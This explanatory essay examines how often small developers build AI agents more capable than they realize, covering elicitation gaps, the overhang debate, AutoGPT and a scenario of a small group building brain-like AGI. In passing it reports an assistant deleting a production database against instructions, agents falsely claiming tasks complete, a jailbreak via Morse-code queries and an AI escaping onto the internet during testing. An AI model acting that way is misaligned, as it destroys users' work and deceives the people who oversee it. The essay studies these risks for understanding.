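# How likely small developers are to build AI systems more capable than they realize

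## What it means to build a system more capable than you know

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. Large companies sell agents, but hobbyists, startups and small research groups now build their own, usually from a model that someone else trained. These builders start out knowing little about the model, and may deploy a system that can do more than they think. People disagree about how often this happens, partly over the evidence and partly because they use the word "capable" loosely.

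A hobbyist rents a model over the internet to help with her home server. The *model* is only the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. She writes a short program that gives the model a shell (a command line through which its text can run other programs), a file for notes between sessions, and a schedule that starts it every hour. Her program is the *scaffold*, which many researchers call a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines, among other things, what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where the notes go and when a run may stop. The model only proposes commands; the scaffold runs each one and returns the result or error as new text, and the loop repeats. Model and scaffold together make the *agent*. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes this as Agent = H[M], where H is the harness and M is the model. The formula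 leaves out the environment (here, the server and its files) and the criteria for success.

*Elicitation* means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's model-testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools, picking the best of many answers, a scaffold, or several copies of the model that criticise each other. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It alters the network itself, so the explainer site AISafety.info does not count it as scaffolding. The hobbyist can fine-tune her model if it is open-weight, meaning anyone may download and alter its trained parameters, or if the company that rents it out offers fine-tuning.

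### Measured capability and the elicitation gap

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. This definition is too loose for counting cases. *Raven* (2026) defines capability more tightly, as relative to a task and holding only for a fixed model, harness and budget. Similarly, let C(m, h, b, t) be the probability that model m, in harness h, with token budget b, completes task t. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write while working on the task. "Completes" means that the job is actually done. *Raven* distinguishes correctness from an agent's own claim to have finished, so the hobbyist who finds "cleanup complete" in the notes file has learned little about C.

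Suppose she first tries the model in a chat window, asks why the server's backups keep failing, and gets a vague list of suggestions. Her trial measured C with almost no harness and a tiny budget. In her scaffold, the same model can open the log files, try a repair, read the error and try again. The gain varies widely by task, but AISI estimates that elicitation can improve capability as much as using five to twenty times more training compute.

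The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation:

gap(t) = max C(m′, h′, b′, t) − C(m, h, b, t)

The maximum is taken over every configuration within reach, and m′ may include a lightly fine-tuned version of m. "Within reach" is the imprecise part of the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the limit at the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that there is no clear boundary because some further improvement is always possible. For the hobbyist, the configuration she puts into use matters more than the theoretical maximum. If she tested in a chat window and then ran the agent every hour for months with shell access, she tested a different system from the one she put into use.

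A success is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin from the definition they think most practitioners hold, which is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, tools). Reliable success in one configuration is therefore enough to show the ability, while a failure rules out only the configuration tested. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and does not lose that ability in a badly lit room.

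The rule needs a qualification, because a right answer can come from luck or memory. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore count only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. They propose testing this by varying the question. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the plus sign is written as "plus". Counting only task-directed outputs also excludes refusals, so if the model declines to look for a security hole, the hobbyist has no evidence about whether it could find one.

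Repeated failures to elicit an ability, across varied and well-built configurations, make it less likely that the system has it, though how much less is a statistical question. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. It cited a system that was found, only after release, to give bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating any test result as a lower bound on capability, which seems right for hobbyists too.

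### Three conditions

A builder has a system more capable than the builder realizes when, for some particular task:

1. the system has the ability, in the configuration that goes into use;
2. the builder believes that it does not, or has no belief about it;
3. nothing corrects the builder before the system is in use.

The first condition concerns the agent as built, not the best its model could do. A model may have a wide elicitation gap on some task while the hobbyist's agent, with a clumsy prompt and a small budget, comes nowhere near closing it. Her agent is then no more capable than she thinks, even though its model could do more than she knows. That can change with little work if she switches to a newer model, raises the budget or installs tools someone else wrote.

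Builders probably have no belief about whether their system can do a given task more often than they have a false one. Someone who wants an agent to tidy a server does not usually ask whether it could break into the neighbour's router. But if having no belief is enough to meet the conditions, almost every builder meets them, because no builder has considered every task and most agents can do something trivial that their builders never thought of. The conditions are therefore useful only if they are limited to tasks where knowing about the capability would change what the builder does, such as by leading her to withhold shell access or read the logs each evening.

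A developer can learn of an unnoticed ability from a trial run, from test results published by the *model maker* (the company that trained the model), or from another user's warning. The third condition is met only if the developer has not learned of it before live use begins. A hobbyist who discovers the ability in a rehearsal on a spare machine does not meet the condition, but one who discovers it in the first hour of live use does.

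### Ability, reliability and propensity

Reliability concerns how often and how consistently a system succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures shows how much reliability can differ from capability. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

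A developer can miss an ability because it is unreliable. If the agent succeeds at some task in one run out of ten and the hobbyist tries it twice, there is an 81 percent chance that she sees two failures and concludes that the agent cannot do it. When the agent then runs hourly on a schedule, the chance of at least one success in 24 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 percent, assuming the runs are independent and each one attempts the task. Whether a one-in-ten success rate counts as an ability depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin tie ability to reliable success, but they let the threshold vary because a single success is already a concern for some harmful acts. A one-in-ten rate is too low to be useful for repairing backups, but high enough to matter for getting out of a restricted account.

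A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do unasked. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass, which is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. They describe both by the probability of a behaviour given the features of the situation and the properties of the system. For a capability, the relevant features of the situation are demands, such as how many steps an attack needs, while for a propensity they are incentives, such as a prompt that presents the act as justified or signs that someone is monitoring.

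Voudouris and colleagues hold that the two are conceptually independent, and I see no reason to doubt it, but test scores mix them.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. A low score can therefore come from caution, and a builder who rewrites the prompt may remove that caution without meaning to.

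### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Fine-tuning makes the definition harder to apply, because when a model improves after further training, the training may have drawn out an existing ability or added a new one. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes the first view. It compares the process to a Formula 1 season, in which teams keep the same chassis and engine but become much faster through adjustments. Its example is a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 with most of the original training untouched. The essay also gives the counterargument that training on millions of worked examples teaches specific skills, and acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

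Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to draw the line with mathematics borrowed from the physics of free energy. They consider training that rewards good responses while holding the model close to its original behaviour. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, R(y) is the reward, β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind multiplies what was there before. For two responses a and b it follows that

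ln(q_a/q_b) = ln(p_a/p_b) + (R_a − R_b)/β

Suppose a good response is a thousand times rarer than a bad one, its reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.1. The right-hand side is −6.9 + 10, or 3.1, so after training the good response is about 22 times more common than the bad one. This looks like a new ability on a benchmark, but the original model already produced the response occasionally. If p₀(y) is zero, training can't make the response more likely, however high its reward.

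Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so checking whether a behaviour has exactly zero probability is of little practical use. Li and Liu instead use *accessible support*, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. Some behaviours lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling finds them, and some in "tails", where they appear only among many samples. Making either kind more frequent is elicitation. Other behaviours sit behind "barriers", chains of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not get through, and some have no support at all. Training that brings these behaviours within reach is creation.

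One objection is that reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, plainly does discover new strategies. Li and Liu reply that it can when search, tools or feedback from an environment carry the model across a barrier, but that the reward alone does not explain the discovery. They answer the complaint that the physics is only a metaphor by saying that they need the form of the equation and claim nothing about thermodynamics. They concede that accessible support has no single estimator and that it shifts with the sampling method and the computing budget. A laboratory that can draw a million samples will therefore find abilities in the tail of the distribution that a hobbyist with ten samples would call new.

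The distinction between revealing an ability and creating one is also blurry for scaffolds. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described it as an open problem to tell when a scaffold reveals an ability the model already has and when it gives the model a new one. Li and Liu count tools and interaction among the things that extend a model's reach, so the hobbyist's shell could count as creating an ability even without any training. This makes no difference to the three conditions, because the agent in use has the ability either way, but it does affect who could have known about the ability. A patient tester could have found a tail ability in the original model, whereas testing that model would reveal little about an ability that came from the builder's additions.

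### Ways of not knowing

Many builders never test their systems for abilities they don't know about. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 25.9 percent had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70.4 percent relied on developers who tested as a side task. The sample is small, and hobbyists, who have no customers, may well test less. Even diligent teams mostly check whether the agent does its job, rather than what else it could do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found few formal benchmarks and a heavy reliance on human judgement (74 percent), partly because most agents work where no quick automatic check exists. For instance, an AI agent's mistakes in insurance work surface only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

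Other builders test weakly, with an old model, no tools or a single plain prompt. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses a hypothetical clinical study to show how such a test can turn into a general belief. The study tests GPT-4o mini with reasoning off and no web search, its abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and a headline then says that AI does. The paper's audit of academic evaluations found these habits in real studies. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category, and only 21.2 percent of full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many of the negative findings stronger tests would reverse. Builders who rely on that literature still inherit its limits without realizing it.

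A builder can also misread a result. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed for two weeks even though its checks had never run. The gate counted violations only among cases that had produced a result. No case had, so the count was zero and the gate passed. The hobbyist makes the same mistake if a bug in her scaffold cuts off the task instructions and she takes the agent's failure as evidence that it can't do the task.

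### Who counts as a small developer

A *small developer* is a hobbyist, startup or small group without a dedicated evaluation team, regardless of revenue or skill. A ten-person firm with two full-time evaluators is therefore not a small developer. The term covers people who only write scaffolds around rented models as well as those who fine-tune open-weight ones.

The definitions are harder to apply when the builder knows that an ability exists but does not expect the agent to use it. The hobbyist knows that a program with a shell can delete files, but she does not expect her agent to delete the family photographs to free disk space. If it does, she has misjudged its propensity, so the second condition fails and the case does not count. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real parallel, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. *PropensityBench*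 (2025) measures this propensity separately from ability by giving agents mock tools that simulate dangerous abilities and testing whether they use them. If the hobbyist had instead thought that the agent's account had no permission to delete anything, she would have been wrong about what her system could do, and the case would count.

The other case is a system that is strong at one narrow task and ordinary at everything else. Specialised scaffolding can realistically produce such a system. AISafety.info gives the example of FunSearch, a scaffold that found better solutions to the cap set problem in mathematics than humans had. If the hobbyist's agent were excellent at spotting exploitable errors in one type of configuration file, and she did not know it, she would meet all three conditions for that task. Capability is relative to a task, so the agent would not need to be strong in general,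 and its skill at this task would not show that it was. Narrow abilities may also be the easiest to overlook because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, most abilities have no benchmark.

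## The dispute over how much unused ability current models hold

A hobbyist who tests her model weakly can miss abilities that other people have already found. She can also miss abilities that nobody has found. Researchers call a stock of undiscovered ability an *overhang*, and they disagree about how large it is in current models. To keep the two kinds of ignorance apart, let K(t) be the best result anyone has shown with her model on task t, and M(t) the best result within reach. If her own test showed C(t), then

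gap(t) = [K(t) − C(t)] + [M(t) − K(t)]

The overhang is M − K. Better testing, or reading what others have done, could close K − C, but closing the overhang takes a discovery. Suppose a developer's model completes 5 percent of a set of repairs in a chat window (C), 60 percent in the best published scaffold (K) and 70 percent in the best scaffold within reach (M). Her total gap, M − C, is 65 points, of which only 10 are overhang.

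Gabriel Alfour argued in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, that current models have a large overhang of unused ability. Several readers disagreed at length.

### Abilities that surfaced after release

Alfour begins with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He writes that people did not know then about most of the abilities they now credit it with, and that they learned of them later by writing better prompts and scaffolds and by inspecting the network's internals. He had the same experience with open models at Conjecture, an AI company, though the post gives no example. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted the month the model was released.

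The replies mostly accept this history but deny that the pattern continues. One commenter even takes reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as evidence that earlier training had left much ability unused. But another thinks the amount of unused ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because model makers now draw out much of it themselves through reinforcement learning. This commenter limits the claim to the kinds of task that makers train on, and to users who use about as much computing on each task as the training did. Li and Liu's equation makes the claim plausible, since a model trained this way can produce on its first attempt what a GPT-3 user needed many attempts to get.

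Alfour answered that the overhang has grown in some respects and shrunk in others, since people pick the easy gains first, and that people consistently underestimate it either way. He cited the "massive returns" to an hour spent learning prompt techniques as evidence. That is a weak argument for an overhang, because other people already know the techniques that can be learned in an hour, so those techniques belong to K − C.

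Another reader asked Alfour for one useful thing that current models could do in theory but nobody was getting them to do. In this reader's experience, models failed for lack of raw intelligence, for instance on difficult bugs or unfamiliar code with complicated logic. The reader also gave little weight to elaborate prompts written for a single task, since a human had supplied part of the thinking. Alfour replied that in three years people will know far more about using today's models, just as they know more now than they did three years ago. If someone has never worked at extracting abilities from models, their failure to think of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

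He is right that nobody can list discoveries in advance. But a third commenter proposed a test that doesn't require this, which is to see whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago can perform at today's level with the best elicitation methods now available. If those models had a lot of unused ability, people have had time to find it.

### Whether companies move on too soon

A model maker has to divide its effort between studying its current model and building the next one. Alfour thinks competition pushes companies towards building the next one. He argues that a company would leave much less ability unused if it started a new generation only once it was confident that it had got everything out of the last.

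If companies were leaving much of their models' ability unused, an outsider with a good scaffold should be able to bring it out. The sceptics doubt that outsiders can. One cited SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent with only a command line and 74 percent with more help. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had worked hard to raise agents' scores on its own tasks. By the sceptics' account, it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the companies to improve their training.

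METR's scaffolds beat many commercial ones of the time, but those were easy to beat. The sceptic who raised the point admitted that some were worse than extremely basic scaffolds. METR (2024) found that a standard scaffold did very poorly until METR added its own code for long outputs and time limits. METR also had trouble finding stronger agents that suited its tests.

Alfour answered by pointing to the coding agents that companies build, such as Cursor and Claude Code, and credited their advantage mainly to scaffolding. He saw no reason to take METR's results as the limit, since METR does not build coding agents for a living. He also argued that evaluators create false confidence if they elicit a model's abilities badly, and do the companies' development work in public if they elicit them well. The sceptics replied that model makers advertise SWE-bench scores and the sellers of scaffolds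 do not, which would be odd if scaffolds raised those scores much.

Later comparisons of scaffolds have had mixed results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for either commercial scaffold over METR's own. But *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Code did so much better than the testers' scaffold at reproducing scientific results that they declared the benchmark solved.

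A builder can also use more computing power on each task. One commenter guessed that spending as much as human wages, or far more, might bring abilities 6 to 12 months early, but thought the cost would make this somewhat impractical. The commenter saw little headroom beyond that because GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive. Another reader objected that this does not follow, since a setting can be a sensible use of money even if further spending would still improve results a great deal.

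Six to twelve months of progress can be a large gain at the pace of 2025. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubled roughly every 3.5 months that year. At that rate, six months of progress multiplies task length by 2^(6/3.5), or about 3.3, and twelve months by about 10.8. Even if the sceptics are right about scaffolds, a hobbyist whose scaffold put her agent only four months ahead of her expectations would have a system that could handle tasks more than twice as long as she thought.

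### Putting a limit on what nobody has seen

Alfour's last premise is that people tend to assume there are no unknowns, because unknowns are hard to think about, and so they underestimate the overhang. This worries him because many safety plans depend on red lines, meaning levels of ability at which a company or government has promised to act. If the overhang is large, a model's real ability could be well past a red line by the time a test shows that the model has reached it.

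One reply is that unused ability can have a rough upper limit even if its exact amount is unknown. Model makers train hard on tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass tests, so elicitation on those tasks should be good. Suppose, pessimistically, that better elicitation would let a model do equally well on messy tasks, whose results are hard to check. The model's unused ability on messy tasks is then no larger than the difference between its current performance on the two kinds of task. The commenter who proposed this conceded that it is hard to say exactly how much skill transfers, but thought the limit was often not too alarming.

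Figures from a Redwood Research post suggest that the limit can be very loose. The author estimates that on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI can complete jobs about 20 times longer than on METR's test suite. The author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the length is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Multiplying the ratios, which the post does not do, gives a factor of 40 to 60 between the best case and everyday work. The pessimistic assumption would allow a hidden ability of that size on messy tasks. The real figure is probably far smaller, because the author attributes most of the 20-fold difference to the nature of the tasks and to real limits in the models, and less to scaffolding.

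Another commenter agreed that a rough limit is useful but thought it too weak for high assurance, because the danger lies in abilities nobody has thought to look for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likewise calls whether elicitation succeeds "a messy empirical question", partly because a model may do better with strategies no human would demonstrate.

Much of what small developers build is for messy tasks, where even the sceptics accept that models may have unused ability. One participant blamed poor elicitation for many of the blunders in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending business, and AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals with ordinary computer programs. Claude Code, which has a better scaffold and more relevant training, made such errors much less often. Others thought models are simply worse at operating graphical programs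 than at writing code. The commenter who proposed the upper limit also conceded that open-weight models may be more dangerous than they look, because a decent amount of elicitation could plausibly make models much more useful to someone developing a biological weapon.

### What came of AutoGPT

Hobbyists had already run something like a mass experiment on the overhang in 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that turned a chatbot into an agent. The user typed in a high-level goal, and the model planned the steps and carried them out without further prompts. Anyone could copy the code and add to it.

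Some commentators expected better scaffolding to make existing models much more capable. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi listed components that would improve even without any advance in AI, including memory, focus and the ranking of subtasks, and thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in ability as a result. A LessWrong commenter was more than 50 percent confident that GPT-4, with the right scaffold, would be enough for roughly human-level general AI. In the discussion of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a participant worried that it was impossible to know when improvements to such a bot had "produced emergent intelligence". This is an early version of the fear that small developers will build systems more capable than they realize.

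The Center for AI Safety wrote in a 2023 newsletter that the early agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. AISafety.info later wrote that some people had expected progress in scaffolding to be fast, almost trivial, and perhaps to lead to general AI, but that this had not happened. It added that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications.

A great many people could work on getting more out of GPT-4, and they needed little skill to start, but no scaffold turned it into a human-level worker. That is strong evidence against a very large overhang, at least one that tinkerers can reach by rearranging prompts. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because most tinkerers probably switched to newer models as soon as they came out, which is what Alfour accuses companies of doing. If so, nobody knows how far a patient effort could have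 taken GPT-4.

Agents improved a great deal in the following years, and most of the improvement seems to have come from training. A participant in another 2025 discussion explained that if a developer gives a model a few general-purpose tools and trains it by reinforcement learning to use them, the model learns much or all of what an elaborate scaffold would have provided. The participant thought scaffolds had brought extremely small gains in general software engineering but larger ones in specialized areas.

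The main counterexample in that discussion was Perplexity, an AI search company. It took about two weeks to partly reproduce OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Perplexity had little time for training in those two weeks, but its version scored about 21 percent on a test of expert questions, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's.

By 2026 a simple loop around a new model could do work far beyond AutoGPT. A researcher at METR (2026) used one with Claude Opus 4.6 to make text versions of two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, which were mostly playable but somewhat broken. A closer look at one of them in July found moderate faults that take time or an experienced player to notice. In the researcher's experience, AI work often looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it. A small developer who only glances at an agent's output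 may therefore overrate the agent.

Forecasters have erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI capabilities. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), another METR researcher found that predictions made on January 14 for software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative only a month later.

### Restatements since the 2025 exchange

In *Import AI 438*, published in December 2025, Clark (2025) announced a "cyber-AI capability overhang" and wrote that people keep finding abilities in AI systems when they try to elicit them. That month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he could be ten times more powerful as a programmer if he properly combined the past year's tools. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes him alongside Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Cherny had started to trace a memory leak (a fault that makes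 a program use ever more memory) by hand when a colleague asked Claude to look into it. Claude found the cause and wrote the fix in one attempt. Cherny thinks newer colleagues often get the most out of the model because they don't remember what older models could not do.

Cherny had built the scaffold himself and still underestimated the agent, which suggests that even skilled developers can make this mistake. But his colleague had a more accurate view, so the knowledge Cherny lacked was available in his own office. The timing also suggests that the ability came with a new model rather than going unused in an old one. In an interview published in October, Karpathy had dismissed the output of coding agents as "slop". Claude Opus 4.5 came out the following month, and the post suggests this release may have changed people's minds. The post also notes that Cherny has an interest in promoting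 his product.

Other programmers in the same discussion were less impressed. One asked Claude Code to add a way for users to resume a session after losing their connection. It could not design a working solution, and when the programmer supplied one, it included the correct change in its plan but omitted it from the code.

OpenAI began using the word "overhang" in January 2026 with a different meaning. According to *How countries can end the capability overhang*, the typical power user relies on about seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the typical user. The accompanying report, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, treats that difference as a practical measure of the overhang. But the difference measures use rather than awareness, and someone who asks only for recipes may know that the model can also write software. OpenAI also profits if people use its product more.

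The most substantial restatement of 2026, a post from Redwood Research, partly supports each side. Its author wrote a scaffold and used it on two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. The author spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally nudged the agent, which did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. The post concludes that the overhang from scaffolding on very large tasks was bigger than previously thought. Basic scaffolds were not enough for these tasks, but the one that worked was not very complicated.

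The author also thinks that scaffolding is quite important when a task would naturally fill at least a third of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. On METR's shorter tasks, better scaffolds might make a moderately big difference, but the models are mostly held back by real limits on their ability. This would explain why METR found no benefit from commercial scaffolds while other people saw large gains on bigger tasks. If the author is right, hobbyists have little hidden ability to find on short tasks, but may find a good deal when they leave agents running on large projects.

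### What each side would expect of a small team's agent

Alfour wrote about large companies and safety policy and did not draw conclusions about small developers, so applying his argument to them is an inference. If a model's maker does not know everything the model can do, a hobbyist can't learn the rest from the maker's published tests. A hobbyist who then adds tools, prompts and running time that the maker never tried may reach an ability that nobody has recorded.

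The last step of the argument is the weak one. The first of the three conditions requires that the small developer's agent have the ability as built. Alfour asks whether today's evaluators can elicit abilities better than engineers will over the next two, five or ten years. An ability that takes ten years of better technique to elicit will not appear in her agent this winter. She also has less money for elicitation than the model's maker, and usually less skill.

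Small developers are numerous enough that some could make even a rare discovery. If one in a thousand stumbled on an unrecorded ability, ten thousand developers would produce about ten cases. At least one case would be almost certain, even though any given developer would almost certainly not produce one. Alfour's argument is much better support for the claim that such cases will occur than for the claim that they are common.

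Neither side made predictions about small teams, but their positions imply some:

| What to look at | If the overhang is large | If the overhang is small |
|---|---|---|
| One model in several scaffolds | A small team's scaffold sometimes adds more than six months of waiting for a better model would | Competent simple scaffolds come close to the best ones on most tasks |
| An old model in a current scaffold | A model from 18 months ago comes close to today's best | The old model stays far behind |
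| When surprises happen | Builders keep finding major abilities a year or more after a model's release | Surprises cluster just after a builder switches to a new model |
| Where surprises happen | In many fields, including well-studied ones such as coding | Mostly in messy tasks, narrow specialities and very expensive runs |
| Who already knew | Often nobody, including the model maker | Usually the maker or other users |

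The last row matters most for interpreting stories about builders surprised by what their systems can do. Such a story fits either column until someone checks whether the ability was unknown to everyone or only to the builder. Small developers may misjudge their own systems even if the sceptics are right. A hobbyist who last tried a chatbot in 2024 could be wrong about nearly everything her new agent can do, even if the overhang is zero.

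The sceptics have the better evidence so far on general coding tasks of moderate length, but the Redwood Research results support Alfour on very large projects. Both sides are discussing existing models, so the table would not cover a small group that invented a new kind of AI.

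## The argument that a small group could invent a far stronger kind of AI

Ten or twenty years ago, people who worried about AI often imagined a small team whose program would go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks, on very little hardware. Most safety researchers now think this is very unlikely or already refuted. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety and brain algorithms, still expects something close to it (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks large language models (LLMs, the kind of model discussed so far) are the wrong type of algorithm, and he expects a small group to find a much stronger type with almost no warning.

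### What Byrnes expects

Byrnes reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Humans can do this, so some algorithm can too. He believes that LLMs will never do it, whatever scaffolds or training people add, but he does not argue for that belief in the post.

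Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has worked out. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of the cortex, and the simulations built on them have no practical use.

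He guesses that one gaming graphics card (GPU) would be enough to run such an AI at human level and speed, and even to train it from scratch. He also puts the training at 1,000 times less computing than LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². A good gaming card from 2023 performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second in ordinary use, which gives

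2 × 10²² / 8.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.6 years.

Byrnes says the run would take "many months" on a single card, which assumes the card's fastest mode. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten would finish in 23 days. One commenter on the post priced 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000, and at that rate the run would cost about $13,000. A startup could easily afford that, and so could some hobbyists.

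Byrnes also estimates that researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to turn an algorithm that seems irrelevant to AGI into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* has millions of person-years for the same stretch. He argues that LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Most of the work would come before the brain-like AI could do anything that LLMs can't. After that, its builders could add neurons, speed it up and make copies. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would finally make sense.

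### Why the builders would get little warning

Byrnes expects the last stretch to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would take the system from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. Until then, the algorithm would have a few enthusiasts and niche uses, and most people would ignore it.

Its developers would also have little reason to release it early. Because training would be cheap, they wouldn't need revenue to pay for computers, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by turning it into a product. Without a release, no users would be helping them discover what it can do. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may well arrive while the developers are still testing and exploring.

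Tests of a brain-like AI would be less informative than tests of an LLM, because a brain-like AI keeps learning. It might fail a task on Monday and work out how to do it by Friday. The model m in C(m, h, b, t) would no longer be fixed, so a test result could go out of date even if nobody changed the scaffold.

Byrnes's argument combines four claims, which can fail separately:

| Claim | Byrnes's version | If it is false |
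|---|---|---|
| A much stronger algorithm exists | The cortex runs one | There is nothing for a small group to find |
| It is cheap to train | One gaming card, or about ten data-centre chips | Large companies probably build it first |
| The last steps are short | 0 to 30 person-years | Builders can study weaker versions along the way |
| The builders don't see it coming | 0 to 2 years, perhaps one training run | They know what they have, so the case does not count |

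The last claim bears most directly on whether small developers would build something more capable than they realize, and it does not follow from the other three. People who set out to copy the cortex are hoping for general intelligence, so many of them would watch for it. They might misjudge when it would arrive but still know what they were building. The scenario also requires all four claims to be true. Someone who gave each claim even odds, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the scenario a 1 in 16 chance. That is the chance of it happening to any developer at all, and the chance for a particular startup is far smaller.

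His scenario also does not fit neatly with the third condition, that nothing corrects the builder before the system is in use, because a system that escapes onto the internet during a test is never put into use in the ordinary sense. It seems reasonable to count a test with internet access as use, since the consequences would be the same.

### Whether someone would have found it already

One objection is that companies have strong reasons to look for a better algorithm, so they should already have found any that is within reach. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has long argued that AI progress will be gradual. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers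 that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He doubts that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof, and adds that many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

His strongest reply is the example of the cortex, but one commenter thought the cortex might run an algorithm that engineers already have in an unfamiliar form. The commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that the gains come from scale. But the rivals may share a limit because they all learn in much the same way, so their results are only weak evidence against a different approach.

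People learn from far less data than LLMs do, so the first claim is plausible. But the brain's algorithm might still need a lot of computing power to run on a computer. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75 percent odds that one high-end gaming machine could run an AGI. That estimate covered running the AGI, not training it, and assumed people had already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. A reader of the post objected that a gaming card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas only a small part of the brain is active at any moment. If the reader is right, the first working version could need far more hardware than a small group can afford.

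### Whether progress would be gradual

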